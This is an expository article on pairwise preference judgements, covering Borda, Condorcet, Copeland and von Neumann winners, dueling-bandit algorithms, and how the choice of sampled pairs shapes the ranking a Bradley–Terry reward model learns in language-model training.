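# Borda scores and dueling-bandit methods for choosing which pairs people compare

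## Pairwise judgements and the problem of choosing the next pair

In a pairwise judgement, a person decides which of two items is better. Researchers and companies collect these judgements to rank wines, search results, paintings and language model answers. One way to turn the wins and losses into a ranking is to sort the items by Borda score, the chance that an item beats a randomly drawn rival. Whoever collects the judgements must also decide which pair to show people next, because 100 items form 4,950 pairs, each pair may need many judgements, and every judgement takes somebody's time. Dueling-bandit algorithms choose each pair using the results so far.

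### Comparing and grading

A mark out of 100 can take a hundred values, while a comparison yields a single bit, and anyone who has the marks can work out the comparisons from them. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested whether marks are also more informative in practice, when people provide them. The study used seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, with 100 people per task. Each person received at random either a version that asked for numbers or a version that asked which of two items had the larger number. The team converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both versions.

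| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
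| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so for those two tasks the error is the share of answers on which people disagreed. Comparing did better in all seven tasks, by a wide margin for distances and a narrow one for taglines. Shah and colleagues infer that people do not compare two items by first scoring each in their heads. The time savings are less impressive than they look, because the comparing version put the items in pairs. If each item appeared in only one pair, people gave half as many answers, and comparing saved much time per answer only for spelling and distances.

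Each comparison holds only one bit, so fewer errors per answer do not show that comparing is better than scoring. Shah and colleagues worked out how small the worst-case error can be after n answers about d items. For scores, the squared error per item is dσ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise in one score. For comparisons, under a model with Gaussian noise, it shrinks at the same rate, d/n, with a constant that depends on the noise and on how far apart the items lie. Comparing therefore gives the smaller error when its noise is low enough, and Shah and colleagues advise first trying both formats on a few items with known answers.

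Experts show a similar pattern. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists both rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings, with five specialists assigned to each of three categories. Agreement among the experts' rankings (Kendall's W, where 1 is perfect) was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts gave many more comparisons than ratings, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the team equalised the number of judgements. Part of the reason is that two people may use a five-point scale differently while agreeing on which painting is better. Comparisons can place one painting above another without showing whether either is good, so Zhao and colleagues used the ratings on which experts agreed to provide an absolute scale.

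### The preference matrix, noise and cycles

Let p(i,j) stand for the probability that a person prefers item i to item j in one comparison. One of the two must win, so p(i,j) + p(j,i) = 1. The table of all these probabilities is the preference matrix. Sui, Zoghi and colleagues, in *Advancements in Dueling Bandits*, use a six-item example whose first four items give this one:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
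| A | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| D | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

The entry in row A, column D means that people prefer A to D in an average of 56 out of 100 comparisons. An item "beats" another if it wins with probability above one half, so A beats every other item here.

A learner sees only single wins and losses, so it estimates each matrix entry p(i,j) by the share of comparisons between i and j that i won. In *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue, Broder and colleagues put an interval around that share. After t comparisons, the true value lies within √(ln(1/δ)/t) of it with probability at least 1 − δ. A beats B with probability 0.53, and it takes roughly 3,300 comparisons to be 95% sure that A is the better of the two. For A against D, where the probability is 0.56, it takes about 830. Halving the margin over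 one half quadruples the number of comparisons needed, which is why close pairs use up most of a budget.

The arithmetic assumes that each judgement is an independent toss of the same coin. That is a fair first approximation, because human judges are noisy. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers labelled the same 50 pairs of chatbot answers and agreed on 80% of them. On 50 pairs of summaries, they agreed on 60%. But judges also share some biases, and collecting more judgements doesn't remove those the way it averages out random errors. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often construct an opinion on the spot from cues in the context, and that the resulting inconsistency is systematic. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of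 prompts.

A preference matrix is transitive if i beats k whenever i beats j and j beats k. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires i's margin over k to be at least as large as both i's margin over j and j's margin over k. The table above satisfies both conditions. Sui and colleagues then change one entry at a time. With p(A,C) at 0.52, the order A, B, C still holds, but the strong condition fails because A now has a smaller margin over C than B has. With p(A,C) at 0.48, the preferences form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. There is then no Condorcet winner, which is an item that beats all the others.

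Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every judge is consistent. The Stanford course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* include an example with pizza. One group of diners ranks pepperoni over mushroom over Hawaiian, another ranks mushroom over Hawaiian over pepperoni, and a third ranks Hawaiian over pepperoni over mushroom. If the groups are the same size, two thirds of diners prefer pepperoni to mushroom, two thirds prefer mushroom to Hawaiian, and two thirds prefer Hawaiian to pepperoni.

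### The Bradley–Terry model

Many methods avoid estimating every entry separately by assuming that each item i has a hidden utility u(i) and that only the difference in utility matters. The best-known version is the Bradley–Terry model:

p(i,j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(i) − u(j))))

If one item has utility 2 and another has utility 1, the difference is 1 and the better item wins with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. A difference of 2 gives about 0.88. Adding 10 to every utility leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the data can determine only the differences between utilities. The function that turns a difference into a probability is called the link function. Here it is the logistic function, while the Gaussian model that Shah and colleagues analysed uses the normal cumulative distribution function.

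The model needs much less data than estimating each pair separately, since 100 items have 100 utilities but 4,950 pairs. It also lets a learner predict the results for pairs that nobody has compared, as long as a chain of comparisons links all the items. If the items fall into two groups with no comparisons between them, more comparisons within each group cannot place one group relative to the other.

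The tradeoff is that the model rules out cycles and requires more than transitivity. In the table above, A beats B with probability 0.53, and B beats C with probability 0.53. Bradley–Terry then requires p(A,C) to be 0.56, but the table has 0.54. A learner that fits the model to such items will get some pairs slightly wrong however many comparisons it collects, and the pairs it gets wrong can depend on which pairs it selects for comparison.

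### The ordinary bandit

The theory of choosing what to try next developed around a simpler problem, the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. A learner has K arms with unknown average rewards. Each round it pulls one arm and receives a reward. Exploitation means pulling the arm that looks best so far, and exploration means trying arms whose average rewards are still uncertain. The learner needs to do both, because it may never find the best arm if it only exploits and keeps pulling bad arms if it only explores.

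Regret is the total difference, over all rounds, between the best arm's expected reward and the expected reward of the arm pulled. If two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.1 to the regret, and 20 such pulls add 2. A good algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round falls towards zero.

One family of algorithms uses confidence bounds to pull the arm with the highest plausible reward. In the version that Stanford sets out, the learner adds a bonus of √(2 ln t / N) to each arm's average reward, where t is the round and N is the number of times it has pulled that arm. Suppose that after 100 rounds one arm has given a reward of 1 in 48 of 80 pulls, and another has done so in 10 of 20. Their averages are 0.60 and 0.50, but the bonus raises their scores to 0.94 and 1.18, so the learner pulls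 the second arm next.

Thompson sampling achieves a similar effect through random draws. The learner keeps a probability distribution over each arm's payoff, draws one value from each, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) describes the usual way to update these distributions when each pull either succeeds or fails. Every arm starts with a Beta(1,1) distribution, which treats all success rates as equally likely. A success adds one to the first parameter and a failure adds one to the second. The two arms above would then have Beta(49,33) and Beta(11,11), and the second would have the higher draw about one time in five. The learner therefore pulls each arm in proportion to the chance that it is the best. In a three-armed example in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017), the arms receive 82%, almost none and 18%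 of the pulls, so the learner rarely pulls an arm it can already rule out.

### Dueling bandits

In the dueling bandit the learner has K items and no payoffs. A round goes like this:

1. The learner picks two items i and j, which may be the same item twice.
2. Someone compares them, and i wins with probability p(i,j).
3. The learner sees which item won and picks the next pair.

The learner never observes a reward or its own regret. Suppose it compares B with D in the table above. The outcome gives information about B against D, but the regret, which counts both items, depends on how far each falls short of A, which was not in the comparison. The learner also cannot treat each item's share of wins as a reward and run an ordinary bandit algorithm, because that share depends on which other items it was compared with.

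The problem comes from search engines. *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) considers how a search engine can learn from its users' clicks. Clicks are a poor measure of relevance because people click on results near the top whether or not they are relevant. Earlier work addressed this with interleaving, which mixes the results of two ranking methods into one list and counts the clicks on each method's results. This shows which method a user prefers but doesn't measure how good either one is. *Multi-Dueling Bandits and Their Application to Online Ranker Evaluation*, a later paper on the same application, reports that interleaving needs one to two orders of magnitude fewer comparisons than judging each method alone.

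Yue and Joachims' algorithm keeps a current ranking method, described by a list of numerical settings, and compares it with a slightly altered copy. If the copy wins, the settings move a step in that direction. They proved that regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^(3/4) if a hidden, smoothly peaked utility and a link function generate the comparisons. They tested the algorithm on simulated users, some built from a Microsoft search dataset. Meanwhile, Yue, Broder and colleagues studied the version with a fixed list of K items. Their example was a company that installs an internal search engine for a new customer and must pick one of K built-in ranking methods.

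### Comparisons as training data for language models

Training language models has since become a major use of pairwise judgements. Developers first train a model on a large body of text and on examples of good answers, then show people two responses to the same prompt and record which they prefer (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). In the two-stage method, developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each response a single score. They usually do this by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula with the score as the utility. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model, since it might otherwise exploit the reward model's mistakes. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model to make the preferred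 response more probable relative to the rejected one, with each probability measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Both methods need many labels, and each label requires someone to read two whole responses. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built reward models, a label took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70, and a team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week.

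Developers can also have another language model judge the pairs. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human-labelled example costs about $1.30, while one that models both wrote and judged costs one to two cents. On general helpfulness, the synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget they tried for both, up to $1,000. But most of its benefit came within the first few hundred dollars, and with $13,000 of human labels, two of the three models they trained beat the best synthetic result. Developers therefore still have reason to choose pairs carefully, even though cheap labels ease the shortage of judgements.

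### Three goals

The right choice of pairs depends on what the collector wants. A company that experiments on live users wants low regret, because each poor item it shows gives a user worse service. It should move quickly to pairs in which both items are good. Once it is sure which item is best, it can compare that item with itself, which adds no regret but provides no new information.

Someone who pays annotators by the comparison is more concerned with sample complexity, the number of comparisons needed to reach a correct answer with a stated probability, than with regret. The answer might be the best item, the top few or a full ranking. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) point out in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* that regret depends on which items the learner compares, while sample complexity counts every comparison equally. A learner that finds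 the best item quickly can stick to it afterwards, which also keeps regret low. But Yue, Broder and colleagues warn that the most efficient methods for finding a maximum when all comparisons count equally spend too much effort on items far from the top to keep regret low.

Developers of language models usually want data from which a model can learn to judge or write responses that nobody has compared yet. Liu and colleagues treat collecting such data as a problem in experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with which measurements to take. Under a logistic model such as Bradley–Terry, a comparison adds information about the utilities in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one of the two responses wins. This product is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one response wins nine times in ten. An even match between two bad responses therefore adds as much information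 as one between two good ones, although a learner designed to keep regret low would avoid the bad pair.

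## The Borda score and other definitions of the best item

Finding the best item requires a definition of "best", because a preference matrix can support more than one answer. One item may beat every rival narrowly while another beats most of them easily. Voting theorists have argued over such cases since the eighteenth century, and designers of dueling-bandit algorithms took their definitions from that debate.

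### A vote count and a probability

The French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed his voting rule in 1770. Each judge ranks all the items, and each item earns one point for every item the judge ranks below it. The item with the most points wins.

Suppose three judges rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. A earns two points from each of the first three judges and none from the other two, for a total of 6. B earns 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 and C earns 2, so B wins.

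The same five judges define a preference matrix, in which p(X,Y) is the probability that a judge picked at random prefers X to Y. All five prefer B to C, for example, so p(B,C) is 1.

| | against A | against B | against C | Points | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 2 | 0.2 |

The Borda score of item i is the average of its entries against its K − 1 rivals:

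s(i) = (1 / (K − 1)) × Σ p(i,j), summed over all j other than i

The Borda score of item i is the chance that i beats a rival drawn uniformly at random. It ranks items in the same order as their total points, where each judge gives an item one point for every rival ranked below it. Out of n judges, n × p(i,j) place i above j, so i's total is n(K − 1) times its Borda score. Here n(K − 1) is 10, so totals of 6, 7 and 2 points give scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2.

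The probability version covers more cases, since judges need not rank everything or even be consistent. In this version, the scores always average one half, because the two entries for each pair add up to 1. A Condorcet winner has every entry above one half, so its Borda score is above average, but another item's score may be higher.

### Condorcet, Copeland and von Neumann winners

In the five-judge example, A is the Condorcet winner because it beats both rivals with probability 0.6, although B is the Borda winner. There can be at most one Condorcet winner, and one always exists if the preferences are transitive and no pair is exactly even. One also exists if the items lie along a line, such as left to right in politics, and each judge likes items less the further they are from that judge's favourite in either direction. The median judge's favourite then beats every rival.

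How often a Condorcet winner exists depends on the application. Foley and Maskin (2025) report that 183 of 185 American ranked-choice elections in which no candidate had a majority of first choices had a Condorcet winner. For search engines, by contrast, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, found that the share of sets of ranking methods with a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the sets grew. They drew the sets from 136 methods in a Microsoft dataset and simulated users looking for general information on a topic. Elections have few candidates, who mostly range along a single political spectrum, while ranking methods have no such ordering.

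The Copeland winner is the item that beats the most rivals. Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015), in *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, chose it as their target because it always exists and is the same as the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. But several items can tie. For example, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each has one win.

A von Neumann winner is a set of probabilities for choosing an item at random so that the chosen item has at least an even chance against every rival. Dudík and colleagues treat the matrix as a game to prove that one always exists. Two players each secretly pick an item, and the player whose item wins the comparison gains a point from the other. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player has a random strategy that secures the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. The game is the same for both players, so its value is zero, and the strategy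 that secures it wins at least half the time. If there is a Condorcet winner, the strategy always picks it.

In one of Foley and Maskin's scenarios, for example, 35% of voters rank X over Y over Z, 34% rank Y over Z over X, and 31% rank Z over X over Y. This creates a cycle in which X beats Y with probability 0.66, Y beats Z with 0.69 and Z beats X with 0.65. In a three-item cycle, each item's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins are 32 points for X over Y, 38 for Y over Z and 30 for Z over X, so the von Neumann winner puts 38% of its weight on X, 30% on Y and 32% on Z. Against Y, this mixture wins with probability 0.38 × 0.66 + 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.32 × 0.31, which is one half.

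| Definition | Five judges | Five judges, C removed | Cycle of X, Y and Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda winner | B | A | Y |
| Condorcet winner | A | A | none |
| Copeland winner | A | A | three-way tie |
| Von Neumann winner | A | A | X 38%, Y 30%, Z 32% |

Y has the highest Borda score in the cycle, 0.515, but the smallest weight in the von Neumann winner. Dudík and colleagues construct a five-item matrix in which the Borda winner is also the Copeland winner but has zero weight in the von Neumann winner. Such cases seem to be rare in practice, at least for Copeland winners. In over 99.9% of the matrices the researchers sampled from the search data, the von Neumann winner gave some weight to at least one Copeland winner.

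### Narrow wins against large ones

*Sparse Dueling Bandits* (Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues, 2015) argues for Borda with a more extreme example. Item c beats every rival with probability 0.51. Item b always beats every rival except c, which it beats with probability 0.49. With ten items, c has a Borda score of 0.51, while b has (8 × 1 + 0.49) / 9, or about 0.94. If the items are T-shirt designs, Jamieson and colleagues think b should clearly win, since customers only slightly prefer c to any other design.

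A critic can answer that a shop printing a single design has no use for the other eight, and that 51% of customers would still rather have c than b. The probabilities don't show how strongly those customers prefer c. They would arise if 51% of customers ranked c first and b second, while 49% ranked b first and c last. This is the same disagreement as in the five-judge example, with a smaller majority and more other options. Whether b is better depends on whether its wins over the other eight designs are evidence of how much people like it.

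### Four arguments for Borda and their limits

**A Borda winner always exists**, although items may tie for the highest score. Zoghi and colleagues warn that an algorithm built to find a Condorcet winner may never reach a decision if there isn't one. This is a serious risk when each comparison is a costly experiment on live users. Copeland and von Neumann winners also always exist, so the Borda winner has this advantage only over the Condorcet winner. The Borda winner also depends on which items are in the pool. Removing C makes A the Borda winner, with a score of 0.6 to B's 0.4, although no judge has changed their mind about either.

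Near-copies make the problem worse. C comes directly below B in all five rankings, as a slightly inferior copy of B would, and adding C makes B win. Also adding an inferior copy of A, directly below A in every ranking, would make A win by 11 points to 9. Dudík and colleagues consider this problem especially important for bandits that choose among decision rules, because a large collection of rules may contain many duplicates. Copeland winners have the same weakness. If A, B and C form a cycle in which A beats B, a second copy of A gives C an extra win and breaks the tie in C's favour. But in the von Neumann winner, the two copies share A's weight and nothing else changes. Someone who uses Borda scores can merge near-copies first, but then has to decide how similar two items must be to count as one.

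**Borda scores use the size of each margin.** A Condorcet or Copeland winner depends only on which entries exceed one half, so a win by 51 to 49 counts as much as one by 99 to 1. With Borda scores, the winner can differ from the item that a majority thinks is best. Three of the five judges think A is the best item, but B has the highest Borda score. The margins measure how many judges prefer one item to another, not how strongly they prefer it. All five judges may think B is only slightly better than C.

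**Borda scores can tolerate estimation error.** Suppose a collector obtains 100 comparisons for every pair in the ten-item example. The chance that c, the Condorcet winner, wins more than half of its comparisons against each of its nine rivals is under 1%. About 38% of the time, b comes out ahead of c and looks like the Condorcet winner instead. With the confidence interval that Yue and colleagues use, it would take about 30,000 comparisons to be 95% sure that a single win probability of 0.51 is above one half. But 100 comparisons per pair would almost never reverse the order of the Borda scores, because b's is 0.94 and c's is 0.51.

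For other matrices, the Condorcet winner is easier to identify. If two thirds of judges rank A over B over C and the rest rank B over C over A, A beats each rival with probability 0.67, which is easy to detect. But A and B have the same Borda score, so no amount of data will separate them on that measure. Which winner is easier to estimate therefore depends on how far the Condorcet winner's probabilities are above one half and how far apart the top Borda scores are.

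**Borda recovers the hidden order when there is one.** Under the Bradley–Terry model, if i has a higher utility than j, then i beats j, and i also has a better chance than j against every third item k. The difference between their Borda scores is

s(i) − s(j) = [p(i,j) − p(j,i) + Σ (p(i,k) − p(j,k))] / (K − 1)

with the sum running over all the other items k. Every term is positive, so i has the higher score. The argument works for any increasing link function.

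Strong stochastic transitivity gives the same order without utilities. If i ranks above j, then i does at least as well as j against any third item k. When k ranks below both, i beats k by at least as large a margin as j does. When k ranks above both, k beats j by at least as large a margin as it beats i. When k ranks between them, i beats k and k beats j.

But the top item is then the Condorcet winner too, so this argument is no reason to choose one definition over the other. Ordinary transitivity does not guarantee that the Borda order puts the Condorcet winner first. The five judges' majority preferences are transitive, with A over B over C, but the Borda order still puts B first. Their preferences violate the strong condition because A beats C with probability 0.6, while B beats C with certainty. Jamieson and colleagues say that real comparisons often violate such conditions.

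### Strategic voting

A judge who knows the rule can help a favorite item win by ranking a strong rival last instead of answering honestly. If one of A's three supporters ranks A over C over B, B loses a point and ties with A. If two of them do so, A wins. Borda knew of the problem and said he had designed his scheme only for honest men. The French Academy of Sciences tried the scheme and later dropped it, partly because members had learned to manipulate it.

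Foley and Maskin give an example based on Alaska's 2022 special election for the US House. Per 100 voters, Nick Begich had 211.5 Borda points, Mary Peltola 200.5 and Sarah Palin 188. If 12 of the voters who ranked Peltola first and Begich second had falsely put Palin second, Begich would have dropped to 199.5 points and Peltola would have won. The false ballots could also have changed the result under Condorcet voting. Begich was the Condorcet winner, but those ballots would have created a cycle, and the result would have depended on the method used to break it. Foley and Maskin describe one method that drops Palin and elects Begich.

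How much this matters outside elections depends on who judges. A paid annotator who sees one pair at a time usually has no stake in the result and may not know which other items are in the pool, but a winemaker who compares their own wine with its rivals has a stake and knows what the other wines are.

### Majority rule and the strength of preferences

The strongest argument for Condorcet methods is that a majority would vote to undo any other result. If B wins, three of the five judges would rather have A. Foley and Maskin point out that any rule other than Condorcet voting must sometimes reject a candidate whom majorities prefer to each rival.

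The best reply for Borda also comes from Maskin, an economist at Harvard. It starts from a theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Arrow showed that, with three or more items, no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet four conditions at once. The method must work for every possible set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences and give no single person control of the result. The collective order of two items must also depend only on how each person orders those two. Arrow called this last condition independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Borda violates it. If the two judges who rank B over C over A move C to the bottom, nobody changes their order of A and B, but B's 7–6 lead becomes an 8–7 lead for A.

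Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that the condition discards useful information. A judge who ranks C between B and A probably sees a bigger difference between B and A than a judge who ranks them next to each other. Maskin proves this for an observer who cannot tell the items apart in advance, and so considers every way of assigning a given set of utilities to the items equally likely. For any three utilities, the gap between the highest and the lowest is larger than either gap between neighbours.

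Maskin therefore relaxes the condition so that the collective order of two items may also depend on how many items each judge places between them. Borda is the only rule that meets both the relaxed condition and several standard ones, such as treating all judges alike, treating all items alike, and responding when a judge moves an item up.

Part of the proof applies directly to the five judges. If three equal groups rank A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B, then A and B must tie. A rule that put A above B would, by the same reasoning with the items renamed, also have to put B above C and C above A, which is impossible in a ranking. Two thirds of these judges place A directly above B, and one third place B above A with C in between. Under the relaxed condition, only these shares affect the order of A and B, so the two must tie in every population with the same shares. A needs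 more than two thirds of the judges to win. It has only three of the five, so B wins. Anyone who thinks A should win has to reject one of Maskin's conditions.

The weak point is the assumption that the observer cannot tell the items apart. If C is a near-copy of B, ranking C between B and A gives almost no information about the size of the gap between them. Maskin replies that people choose a voting rule before they know which items it will rank. That justifies the assumption when they choose the rule, but it doesn't stop someone who knows the rule from adding copies later.

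Maskin's proof also assumes a continuum of voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finite groups by adding an axiom that a small change in voters' preferences should not affect the outcome too much. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves a similar result for finite groups and more than three candidates. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules for exactly three candidates that meet the relaxed condition and other sensible criteria but are far from Borda. Maskin excludes one of these rules by requiring that if several groups separately arrive at the same strict ranking, its top item must also win when the groups combine.

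Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, relax Arrow's condition in a different way and, with five other axioms, arrive at a different method of deciding which candidate defeats which. The axioms behind Borda show what someone accepts by choosing it, but they do not prove that everyone should choose it.

### Maximal lotteries

When the entries of the matrix are shares of voters, voting theorists call a von Neumann winner a maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) argue in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that developers should train language models to approximate one. Their strongest argument is that a maximal lottery extends the majority principle to cycles, because no other item or lottery has a better than even chance of being preferred to it. The lottery also chooses the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, and adding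 exact copies of an item does not affect it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof that, among rules that return probabilities, only maximal lotteries satisfy a version of Arrow's conditions.

They tested the idea on the five-judge example, with blue as A, red as B and green as C. They generated 2,048 comparisons from the judges' rankings and trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on them to name a favourite colour. The copy trained with a reward model named red almost every time, as expected if a reward model learns the Borda order from evenly sampled pairs. When green was left out of the data, it named blue. The copy trained to approximate a maximal lottery named blue in both cases. When the judges' preferences formed a cycle, this copy named each colour about a third of the time, while the copy trained with a reward model settled on one. The experiment confirms that the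 two methods produce the winners theory predicts, but it doesn't show that people would be happier with blue.

Borda's defenders can reply that a tiny change in opinion can completely change a maximal lottery. In the T-shirt example, the lottery always picks c. If c's chance of beating b fell from 0.51 to 0.49, it would always pick b, while neither design's Borda score would move by more than about 0.002. In the cycle of X, Y and Z, the lottery picks Z 32% of the time, although 69% of voters prefer Y to Z and Z has the lowest Borda score. A lottery is also awkward for a shop that can print only one design. That matters less for a language model, which normally draws its responses at random. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a regularised von Neumann winner as the goal of training.

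## How the choice of pairs changes the ranking that a reward model learns

In the experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues, the reward model favoured B, the five judges' Borda winner, over A. A theorem about the Bradley–Terry model explains this result. The theorem depends on how the collector samples pairs, so different sampling can put a different item first.

### A fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks by Borda score

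The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single utility, but people who compare the same two responses often disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) attributes such disagreement to hidden context, which is any information that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the criterion they apply or a passing error. The paper proves that the fitted utilities rank responses by Borda score, whatever the hidden context. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal sampling of every pair, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

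The proof starts from what it means to fit the model. Write σ for the logistic function. The best-fitting utilities maximise

Σ p(i,j) × log σ(u(i) − u(j))

with the sum running over all ordered pairs of different items. A small increase in u(i) changes this sum at a rate of Σ [p(i,j) − σ(u(i) − u(j))], now summed over i's rivals j. At the maximum the rate must be zero for every item, so

Σ p(i,j) = Σ σ(u(i) − u(j))

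The left side is the average number of wins for item i when it is compared once with each rival. The right side is the fitted model's prediction of that number. If the prediction were too low, raising u(i) would improve the fit.

Adding one half to both sides, as if each item had also tied with itself, makes the right side Σ σ(u(i) − u(j)) over all items j, including i. This sum is the same increasing function of u(i) for every item, so an item with more wins must have a higher fitted utility. The Borda score is the number of wins divided by K − 1, so it gives the same order as the fitted utilities.

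For the five judges, the fitted utilities are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

| | Share of judges | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| A preferred to C | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| B preferred to C | 1.00 | 0.82 |

A's total is 1.20 in both columns, as the proof requires, but the columns differ for all three pairs. The model predicts that B beats A in 58% of comparisons, although 60% of the judges prefer A. More data from the same judges would not correct this.

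Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equality of observed and predicted wins to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. They also apply the theorem to the language model itself, showing that in the ideal case training shifts probability towards responses with higher Borda scores. Training multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that increases with its score, so a response that the starting model almost never produces may still be rare afterwards.

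Real reward models do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly. A neural network scores all responses with the same parameters, so training cannot change one score without affecting others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model restricted to a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the other, which an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit never does. Without these limits, training would produce the Borda order, but an actual reward model may rank responses differently.

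Developers can also change the learned ranking by replacing the judgements on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the reward model. Halpern and colleagues report that many do this. The model then ranks each response by how many other responses it beats, which is the Copeland rule. For the five judges, that would put A first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review by An and Du (2026), describes training losses in general as implicit rules for aggregating preferences.

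### Drawing rivals from another distribution

Suppose the collector draws both items of each pair independently from a distribution q, and discards any draw that pairs an item with itself. A comparison between i and j then has a weight proportional to q(i) × q(j), and the condition for the best fit becomes

q(i) × Σ q(j) × [p(i,j) − σ(u(i) − u(j))] = 0

The factor q(i) cancels. As before, the fitted utility rises with a score that sums the item's results, but each rival now counts in proportion to its share of the draws:

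s_q(i) = Σ q(j) × p(i,j), with p(i,i) = ½

The fitted order therefore follows a Borda score whose opponent distribution is q. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem in this general form.

In the five-judge example, B's score minus A's is −0.1 × q(A) − 0.1 × q(B) + 0.4 × q(C). The three shares add up to 1, so the difference equals 0.5 × q(C) − 0.1. B leads A only when C makes up more than one fifth of the draws, however the rest are split between A and B. With uniform draws, C's share is one third and B leads by 0.63 to 0.57. If C's share falls to 10% and A and B have 45% each, A leads by 0.555 to 0.505, even though the judges and their preferences are the same.

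Suk and Agarwal (2024), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion*, use weighted Borda scores to connect two definitions of the best item. Equal weights on all rivals give the ordinary Borda score. If all the weight is on the Condorcet winner, each item's score is its chance of beating that winner, so the Condorcet winner scores one half and no rival scores more. In the five-judge example, A would score 0.5 and the other two 0.4. But the Condorcet winner is unknown at the start, so a learner has to learn the weights as well as the scores.

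DPO has no separate reward model, but the order in which it favours responses also depends on q. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that this dependence on how the collector sampled responses remains even with unlimited data. The paper's example is a survey question about how likely people are to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda ranking is sensitive to whether the distribution over the answers is uniform or has a fifth of its probability moved elsewhere.

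### Unequal rivals and adaptive sampling

A single q describes the data, and raw win rates are comparable, only if every item is compared with the same mix of rivals. Suppose a collector compares A with B 100 times, B with C 100 times and A with C only 10 times, and the results match the judges' preferences exactly. B wins 140 of its 200 comparisons and A wins 66 of its 110, so B has the higher win rate, 0.70 to 0.60. But half of B's comparisons were with C, which it always beats, while only one in eleven of A's were. A Bradley–Terry fit accounts for the strength of the rivals and ranks A first, 0.25 ahead of B in utility.

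If the Bradley–Terry model were true, this correction would be exact. Han, Luo and Xu (2026) proved in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* that the fitted utilities converge to the true ones under a wide range of comparison schedules. The schedule affects how fast the errors shrink, and the error for two items depends on how well chains of comparisons connect them. But no set of utilities can match the five judges' preferences on every pair, so the fit has no true utilities to converge to. It is a compromise, and pairs with more comparisons have more influence on it.

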